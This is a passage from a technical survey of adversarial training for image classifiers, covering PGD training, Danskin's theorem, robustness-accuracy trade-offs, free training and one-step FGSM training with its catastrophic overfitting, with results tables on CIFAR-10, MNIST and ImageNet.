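PGD deals with the inner problem of finding a harmful change. To solve the outer problem, the trainer needs to know how the worst-case loss responds to the weights. This looks difficult, because a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, lets the trainer ignore that effect. Let

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

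be the worst-case loss for one image. Suppose that the loss has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The trainer can find the worst perturbation, treat it as fixed, and compute the gradient as in ordinary training.

Adding a weight θ to the earlier example shows how this works. Let the loss be $\theta\delta - \delta^2/8$. For θ between 0 and 2, the loss is largest at δ = 4θ, where it equals 2θ², so the derivative of the worst-case loss is 4θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which is also 4θ at the maximum.

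Training uses the wrong gradient when the attack finds a poor perturbation. FGSM's end point at δ = 8 would give a derivative of 8. An attack stuck at δ = 0 would give a derivative of zero, so the weight would never change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a similar failure to explain why training needs a good solution to the inner problem.

Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged, and many contain max-pooling units, which keep only the largest of several values. Both have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land on a kink. The theorem also requires the global maximum, while PGD may find only a local one. They argued that the theorem still holds within a smaller region where that local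 maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, but not necessarily on the true worst case.

They also wrongly concluded, as a corollary, that if several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a small step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

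When two perturbations tie for the highest loss, a gradient step computed at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. For example, a model with two weights might have losses of $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2$ and $\theta_1 - 3\theta_2$ under two perturbations, which tie when $\theta_2 = 0$. The gradient at the first perturbation is (1, 3), and a step of size $s$ against it lowers the first loss by $10s$ but raises the second by $8s$. From a tie, the worst-case loss therefore rises by $8s$, although lowering $\theta_1$ alone would have reduced both losses. Near-ties may be common in practice, since PGD finds many peaks of almost equal height.

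Latorre and colleagues designed an update that avoids this problem. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch). PGD training worked better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which the researchers say current theory can't explain.

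Other theoretical results are mixed. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves, under further assumptions, that training converges if the attack comes close enough to a maximum of the loss. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that if the attacker and a linear classifier take turns giving their best response to each other, the process may never converge, even though a robust equilibrium exists. The main justification for the weight update is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training, and the trained networks resisted attacks not used in training.

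### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with these results at 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
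| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had described, and had no robustness to PGD. The random-step attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used to detect masking on ImageNet did not reveal the problem here, since the wide FGSM-trained network was 95.0% accurate under it. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training fails in this way at large budgets. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so training on FGSM is reasonable.

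PGD-trained networks did not show the warning signs of gradient masking. Attacks were stronger when they used more steps and when the attacker knew the network's weights. Under seven-step PGD, the wide network scored 50.0% when the attack used its own weights, 64.2% on examples made against an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on examples made against an ordinary network. The one-step-trained ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had scored lower on examples made against other networks than on examples made with its own weights.

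Network size mattered more for PGD training than for ordinary training. With PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.1 points. With ordinary training, it raised clean accuracy by only 2.5 points. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image.

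"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives a geometric explanation for why robust training can require a larger network. Ordinary training has to separate points, and a straight line may be enough. Robust training has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around those points, which can require a much more complicated boundary. A network too small to represent this boundary loses accuracy on clean images and may fail to learn anything useful.

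The main MNIST network was larger, with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. After PGD training, it scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. Examples transferred from an independently trained copy were again weaker and left accuracy at 95.7%.

Part of this success is specific to MNIST. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as thresholds that turn every pixel value below some level into zero, so small changes to dark pixels don't affect the rest of the network. This works well for digits that are nearly pure black and white, but not for colour photographs. However, when thresholds were built into networks by hand, PGD still fooled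 those networks on every test image.

### Other budgets and norms

The training budget largely determines where the robustness ends. Under PGD, accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, it dropped sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to fix this by retraining the same network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed at every budget above 0.3. Above 0.5, no method could have succeeded, because the attacker can turn every image a uniform grey.

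Robustness in one norm only partly carries over to another. Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained networks with an ℓ2 version of PGD and found that the MNIST network kept good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, where some changes could confuse a person. That accuracy is an upper bound on the network's ℓ2 robustness, because it was measured with a single gradient attack and the network's thresholds remove some of the gradient. Athalye and colleagues, citing the L1-based attack, concluded that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, similarly concludes that PGD training mainly protects against the type of attack used in training.

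### The record against later attacks

Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to attack them. The networks' original accuracy under attack was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, and it fell by less than two percentage points on each dataset over the next three years. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) reports that the best attacks by October 2018 had reduced it to 88.79% on MNIST and 44.71% on CIFAR-10. In 2020, AutoAttack reduced it to 88.50% and 44.04%.

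Many other defences failed over the same period. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues attacked the four CIFAR-10 defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. PGD training kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The cascade method of Na and colleagues did not obfuscate gradients, but its accuracy was only 15% at about half that limit. Athalye and colleagues noted that the 2017 evaluation of PGD training had already included every test on their list for gradient masking, and that their own attacks succeeded on some images but did not contradict its results.

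Croce and Hein tested 24 other CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and 15 were less robust than the 2017 network. Seven of those 15 had a higher reported robust accuracy than it did. The most robust networks in the comparison all used variations of PGD training.

Even if PGD is the strongest gradient attack, AutoAttack's results on MNIST show that resistance to gradient attacks doesn't guarantee the same resistance to other attacks. The two improved versions of PGD each left the 2017 network with 90.57% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, reduced it slightly further, to 88.56%. Square Attack therefore found adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, possibly because the thresholds in the network's first layer hide some of the gradient.

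### The cost of PGD training

Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once forwards, to compute the loss, and once backwards, to compute the gradient. Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, and the steps can't run in parallel because each starts where the last one ended. With seven steps, a batch needs eight passes in each direction, seven for the attack and one for the weight update. This takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training and four times as much as FGSM training, which needs two passes in each direction. Training with the 40-step attack on MNIST needs 41.

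The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the need for a larger network adds to the computation required for training. A layer with ten times as many inputs and ten times as many outputs has a hundred times as many weights, and most layers in the wide CIFAR-10 network grew this way. ImageNet has larger images and far more of them, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues still described adversarial training at that scale as difficult. After training, classifying an image takes no more computation than with an ordinary network of the same size.

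### The loss of clean accuracy

PGD training reduced the wide network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and the narrow network's from 92.7% to 79.4%. The loss persists in later work and varies by dataset. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture and found average gaps of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet under ℓ∞ budgets, but only 3.5 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) presents TRADES, a method that lets the trainer choose the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

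Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues give the best-known explanation of why robust classifiers can be less accurate in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They argue that ordinary classifiers get part of their accuracy from features that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A robust classifier cannot rely on these non-robust features.

They proved that this can happen in an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One robust feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η is small. With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the sign of their average gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

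An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can flip the sign of every weak feature's mean. Their average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same budget barely affects the robust feature, whose two values are 2 apart. A classifier that uses only the robust feature therefore scores 95% with or without the attack.

No classifier can do much better on both measures. After the attack, an example from class +1 usually has a robust feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. A clean example from class −1 looks the same when its robust feature is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same answer. This combination makes up 95% of attacked examples from class +1 but only 5% of clean examples from class −1, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust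 accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weakly predictive ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images, especially on MNIST, but the benefit shrinks and then reverses as the training set grows.

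Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that real image datasets impose such a limit. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, more than three times the 0.063 at which perturbing both images by 8/255 could make them identical. They proved that when classes are this well separated, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. It assigns each image to the class with the closest possible member. The classes in the artificial problem overlap, so the proof doesn't apply there.

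Yang and colleagues instead blame current training methods, particularly because the networks they produce perform poorly on new images. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Adding dropout raised clean test accuracy to 85.20%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 43%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%.

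They prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but their proof assumes knowledge of every image that could belong to each class, whereas a trainer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any size of training set, there are problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust from the available data. Tsipras and colleagues had likewise allowed that perfect classifiers might exist for real datasets while networks still depended on non-robust features. The separation between classes therefore shows that the trade-off is avoidable in principle on these datasets, but it does not rule out non-robust features as the cause in practice.

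More recent work suggests that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training perturbations for these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable setting raised clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness. With a ResNet-18, a common small network, their full method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. According to Bunzel, an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% on clean images, so the method recovered less than a tenth of the gap in clean accuracy.

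## One-step training comes close to PGD, 2019 to 2020

Seven-step PGD training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. In 2019, "free" adversarial training removed almost all of this extra computation by reusing computations from the weight update for its attack steps. In January 2020, FGSM training from a random start produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. Both methods equalled the robust accuracy published for PGD training in 2017. However, PGD training with the same small network and speed-ups still achieved robust accuracy four to five percentage points higher.

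### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, wanted to make adversarial training practical for ordinary research groups. Adversarially training the wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU), and two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs for ImageNet.

Their method relies on how a network computes gradients. A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers. At each layer it computes the gradient for that layer's weights and the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs. Going one step further, to the image itself, gives the input gradient at almost no extra cost. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the two gradients share most of their terms. PGD training computes them in separate passes, while free training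 uses both from the same pass:

```
δ ← 0
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        in one backward pass, compute the gradients of L(θ, x + δ, y)
            with respect to θ and with respect to the image
        θ ← θ − learning rate · gradient for θ
        δ ← δ + ε · sign(gradient for the image)
        δ ← clip δ to [−ε, ε]
```

One pass gives only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. With m = 8, each batch gets eight attack steps and the network gets eight weight updates. To keep the total computation constant, training runs for an eighth as many epochs, 25 instead of 200.

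Unlike in PGD training, the weights change between attack steps, each step has the full size ε, and δ carries over from one batch to the next, so each new batch starts with perturbations computed for other images.

Repeating batches can itself reduce accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues measured this by training without any attack, and found that clean accuracy fell as m rose. Even at m = 16, though, it stayed above the 87.25% of the PGD-trained network. With the attack included, the wide network gave these results at 8/255:

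| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training was slightly more robust than PGD training and took about a seventh of the time. Giving the attack ten random restarts lowered the free-trained model's robust accuracy only to 46.33%, and plots of the loss around two test images showed no sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, free training was more accurate than PGD-7 training on both clean images (62.13% vs. 59.87%) and attacked images (25.88% vs. 22.76%).

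YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), another method from 2019, saves time by recomputing only the first layer's part of the gradient in some attack steps. When Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and batch size as YOPO, their method and YOPO both scored 48.0% under PGD-20.

On ImageNet, free training took less than 50 hours on four GPUs at a budget of 2/255. With m = 4, the network classified 64.4% of clean images correctly and 43.4% under 100-step PGD. At 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with training on two-step PGD. Free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD, and its clean accuracy was about four points lower, but it took 50 hours instead of 174. Free training of a network with three times as many layers reached 36.0% robust accuracy and still took less time than the PGD run. Free training is still used, for example in *Defense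 That Attacks* (2025), which studies whether robust networks produce adversarial examples that transfer better.

### FGSM with a random start

In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) asked why networks from free training resist PGD while those trained on ordinary FGSM do not, even though every attack step in free training is a full-sized FGSM step. One difference is that free training starts its attack on each batch from the changes left over from the previous batch, whereas FGSM starts from the original image. Changes made for other images are unlikely to be a good starting point, so Wong and colleagues guessed that any start away from the original image would work.

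They tested this by adding a uniform random start to FGSM:

$$\delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \Pi\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y))\big)$$

Each pixel value starts at a random point within the budget and moves up or down by α, and Π clips the result as in PGD. Like FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient. Wong and colleagues recommend α = 1.25ε, which is 10 levels for a budget of 8.

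Suppose that raising a pixel value increases the loss. If the random start lowers the value by 7 levels, the step of 10 leaves it 3 levels above the original. If the start raises it by 1, the step takes it to 11 and clipping brings it back to 8. Over all possible starts, five in eight such values end at the limit of 8, and the rest are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The share that reaches the limit is half with a step of 8 and rises to all of them with a step of 16.

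In R+FGSM, the earlier attack of Tramèr and colleagues, the random half-step and the gradient half-step either add up or cancel out, so each pixel value changes by the full ε or not at all. Wong and colleagues compared the two designs on MNIST at ε = 0.3, training ten networks for each combination of start and step:

| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
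| Up or down by 0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| Up or down by 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The uniform start made the biggest difference, and the longer step helped only when combined with it. R+FGSM's results varied so much that some runs must have produced fairly robust networks while others failed almost completely. A single run, such as the one that gave Tramèr and colleagues 18.0% under PGD, could easily be misleading.

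### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the wide one of 2017. They trained the FGSM networks for 30 epochs and tested all their networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. These are their averages over three runs at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
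| FGSM, start from previous batch's changes, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Switching to a random starting point, with no other change, raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. Starting from the previous batch's changes worked nearly as well, which supports the guess about free training. Robust accuracy also rose as the step size grew to 10 levels, but fell to zero for steps above 11.

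The two failed settings have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect these failures. In each failed run, the network was fairly robust at first, then lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs, even on its own training images. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting and could detect it by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch. Stopping training at that point gave 38.86% robust accuracy for FGSM without a random start and 40.38% for the step size of 16/255, but left clean accuracy at only about 71%.

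### Exact verification on MNIST

Networks trained on one-step attacks had often seemed robust because of gradient masking, so resistance to PGD was not fully convincing evidence of robustness. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues could verify the robustness of small networks exactly. They trained one network on random-start FGSM and another on 40-step PGD, both at ε = 0.3. Each had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 units.

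Such a network behaves linearly as long as none of its ReLU units switches between zero and non-zero output. A solver can therefore represent each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable and search all combinations for a harmful change. It either finds one or proves that none exists, which gives the exact robust accuracy instead of an upper bound.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 | PGD attack, ε = 0.3 |
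|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |

At ε = 0.1, the two networks are equally robust, and the PGD attack overestimated the robustness of each by less than a percentage point. The FGSM-trained network's robustness at this budget is therefore real. The solver would have taken too long at the training budget of 0.3, where the PGD-trained network was 1.1 points ahead under the PGD attack. Networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are too large for this kind of check.

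### Where the speed came from

Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks quickly and cheaply. One is a cyclic schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum in the first half of training and falls back to zero in the second. With this schedule, CIFAR-10 networks need tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The other technique is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This saves memory and is much faster on GPUs with suitable hardware.

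They gave all three methods both techniques, tuned the maximum learning rate for each, and looked for the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

(An epoch of free training here counts each repeat of a batch separately, so 80 epochs means ten passes through the data.)

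The time per epoch depends on the number of forward and backward passes. Dividing the seconds by the passes gives about 13 seconds per pass for every method, so the rest of the attack adds almost no time.

An epoch of FGSM training takes a quarter of the computation of a PGD-7 epoch, but FGSM needed 15 epochs where PGD needed ten, so it was 2.8 times faster overall. Free training needed the least computation per epoch but gained less from the cyclic learning rate, so it took as long as PGD.

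The headline comparison was with the 2017 PGD code, which took 4,966 minutes (nearly 83 hours) on the same hardware, about 780 times as long as the six-minute FGSM run. The smaller network, the two techniques and a much shorter run made PGD-7 itself 284 times faster. Switching from PGD to FGSM accounted for only the remaining factor of 2.8.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with random-start FGSM for 15 epochs, starting with small versions of the images and moving to larger ones. This took 12.1 hours on four GPUs. Free training took 52.2 hours on the same machine, or 38.8 with mixed precision.

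| Budget | Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM, random start | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% |
| 4/255 | FGSM, random start | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% |

FGSM was about as robust as free training, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5 points lower at 4/255. Some of FGSM's speed came from working better with a short training schedule. Free training reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy at 4/255 with the same schedule and computation.

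This comparison did not include a PGD-trained network. The closest is the two-step PGD network of Shafahi and colleagues, which scored 36.3% at 4/255 under a similar attack without restarts, six points more than FGSM. The ImageNet results therefore show that FGSM can match free training, but not that it can match PGD.

The random start also seems to have been unnecessary at these budgets. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained ImageNet networks on the same schedule with and without it, and none of them collapsed. At 2/255, robust accuracy was 42.1% without the random start and 41.1% with it. At 4/255, it was 30.6% without and 27.8% with. They did not repeat these runs with different random seeds, so the small differences may be due to chance.

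### How close one-step training comes to PGD

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they compared their FGSM-trained network's robust accuracy of 46.06% with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training. The PGD figure came from a different, much wider network and was measured with a weaker attack of 20 steps without restarts. Both differences favoured the PGD figure, so matching it with a small FGSM-trained network was an achievement.

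PGD training was still more robust than FGSM training when both used the same network, speed-ups and attack. PGD-7 reached 50.69% accuracy under attack, 4.6 points more than FGSM, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower and it took 5.7 times as long to train. These results support the view that training with a weak attack provides most of the robustness and a stronger attack adds some. That is a weaker claim than the one Wong and colleagues made, which was that defenders need strong attacks only for testing.

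The published figure was below what PGD training could achieve. The small network scored about five points higher after 40 epochs of PGD training than the wide one had after about 200. One likely reason is robust overfitting, in which PGD-trained networks become less robust on new images if training goes on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect a month later in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

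Andriushchenko and Flammarion found nearly the same gap in their own runs. They trained a ResNet-18 with five random seeds and tested it on 1,000 images at 8/255, again with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.92% | 45.90% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% |

Two-step PGD closes two-thirds of the gap between FGSM and PGD-10 and needs three passes per batch, only one more than FGSM. The FGSM network's robust accuracy fell further under AutoAttack, to 42.80%.

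One-step training also fell somewhat short of PGD training under the ℓ2 norm. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) replaced the sign step with a step along the gradient itself and trained 50-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, one-step training took 2.9 hours, compared with 9.1 for PGD-7. The one-step networks did better than the PGD-trained ones against small test attacks but worse against large ones.

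Random-start FGSM also trails PGD in more recent tests under AutoAttack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, using the same 100-epoch schedule and three random seeds for each. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, and free training averaged 44.34%. PGD training reached 50.49% with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights. The benchmark also applies weight averaging to the one-step methods. A second PGD baseline, listed without weight averaging, scored 44.33%. Whether a one-step method appears to match PGD therefore still depends heavily on how well the PGD network was trained.

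Newer one-step methods nearly match PGD training. Three that Pan and Yao tested scored between 49.89% and 50.10% in about 40% of PGD's training time. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces another one-step method, still treats multi-step training as the upper bound.

### A proposed explanation

Wong and colleagues suggested that random-start FGSM works because adversarial examples in training need to cover the whole range of allowed changes. Ordinary FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, and R+FGSM changes each by ε or not at all. A network trained only on changes of these sizes could learn to resist only those sizes. Starting from uniform random noise and taking a step of 1.25ε produces some of the sizes in between.

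Two of their observations fit this hypothesis. On a collapsed network, more of the changes PGD found were intermediate in size than on a robust network, where most were close to the limit. Training also collapsed with a step of 16/255, which pushes every pixel value to the limit despite the random start. But neither observation shows that the lack of variety caused the collapse, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected the hypothesis later in 2020 after testing it directly.

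## Why one-step training works and why it can suddenly collapse

One-step training works while the loss is nearly linear in the image within the perturbation budget, because a single gradient step then finds close to the worst change. It collapses when the loss becomes sharply curved around the images and the gradient no longer points to harmful changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion established this link in 2020 and found that a random start only raises the budget at which the collapse occurs. By late 2026 the best one-step methods matched PGD training on the standard benchmarks in about half the time, but researchers still disagreed about what triggers the collapse.

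### The collapse and its first remedy

Wong and colleagues named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting. It affects even the training images, whereas robust overfitting is a gradual decline that affects only new images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, its accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero within an epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been almost as strong as PGD.

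Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, independently described the same divergence. When they trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, its losses under FGSM and PGD were close after 4,000 weight updates and far apart after 60,000. Its scores for FGSM and iterative examples of the same images began to separate after about 8,000 updates, while in a PGD-trained network they stayed close throughout. One of their remedies adds the distance between the two sets of scores to the training loss.

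The simplest remedy is to stop training early, using the PGD check on training images that Wong and colleagues described. For FGSM without a random start, early stopping raised robust accuracy from zero to 38.86%, still 12 points below PGD training. Clean accuracy fell, probably in large part because the run ended after 7.9 of its 12.4 minutes, while the learning rate was still high.

FGSM with early stopping falls further behind PGD in robust accuracy at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10.

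### When one gradient step is enough

FGSM finds the worst change exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To measure how nearly a network meets this condition, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random change within the budget, and the average is over images and random changes. The value is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 if they are at right angles.

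In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell just as abruptly. Alignment also declines during PGD training, but gradually.

An untrained ResNet-18 has a gradient alignment of about 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for a network with a single convolutional layer and random weights, alignment is close to 1 at small budgets and at least 0.5 at any budget if there are enough filters and image patches. FGSM training therefore begins with an accurate attack and can make real progress before any collapse.

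### Testing the variety explanation

Wong and colleagues had proposed that training needs perturbations of many sizes, which a random start provides. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the variety from PGD training. They ran PGD-10 as usual, then set the change in each pixel value to +ε or −ε, whichever was nearer. The resulting perturbations lie at the corners of the budget, as FGSM's do.

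This version of PGD training reached 50.64% robust accuracy at 8/255, averaged over five seeds, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 and zero for FGSM. Since it did not collapse as FGSM did, variety is not essential. Corners are enough, provided that the attack picks harmful ones. The experiment does not show whether variety can help a weaker attack that often picks badly.

### A random start shortens the perturbation

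The alternative explanation is that a random start makes the average change smaller. In the earlier example with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 10, five in eight pixel values end at the limit and the rest are spread evenly between 2 and 8, where the average square is 28. The mean square over all values is

$$\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot 64+\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 28=50.5$$

and its square root is 7.1 levels, compared with 8 for FGSM. For an image with $d$ pixel values and a step α of up to 2ε, Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived the general formula:

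$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2}=\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

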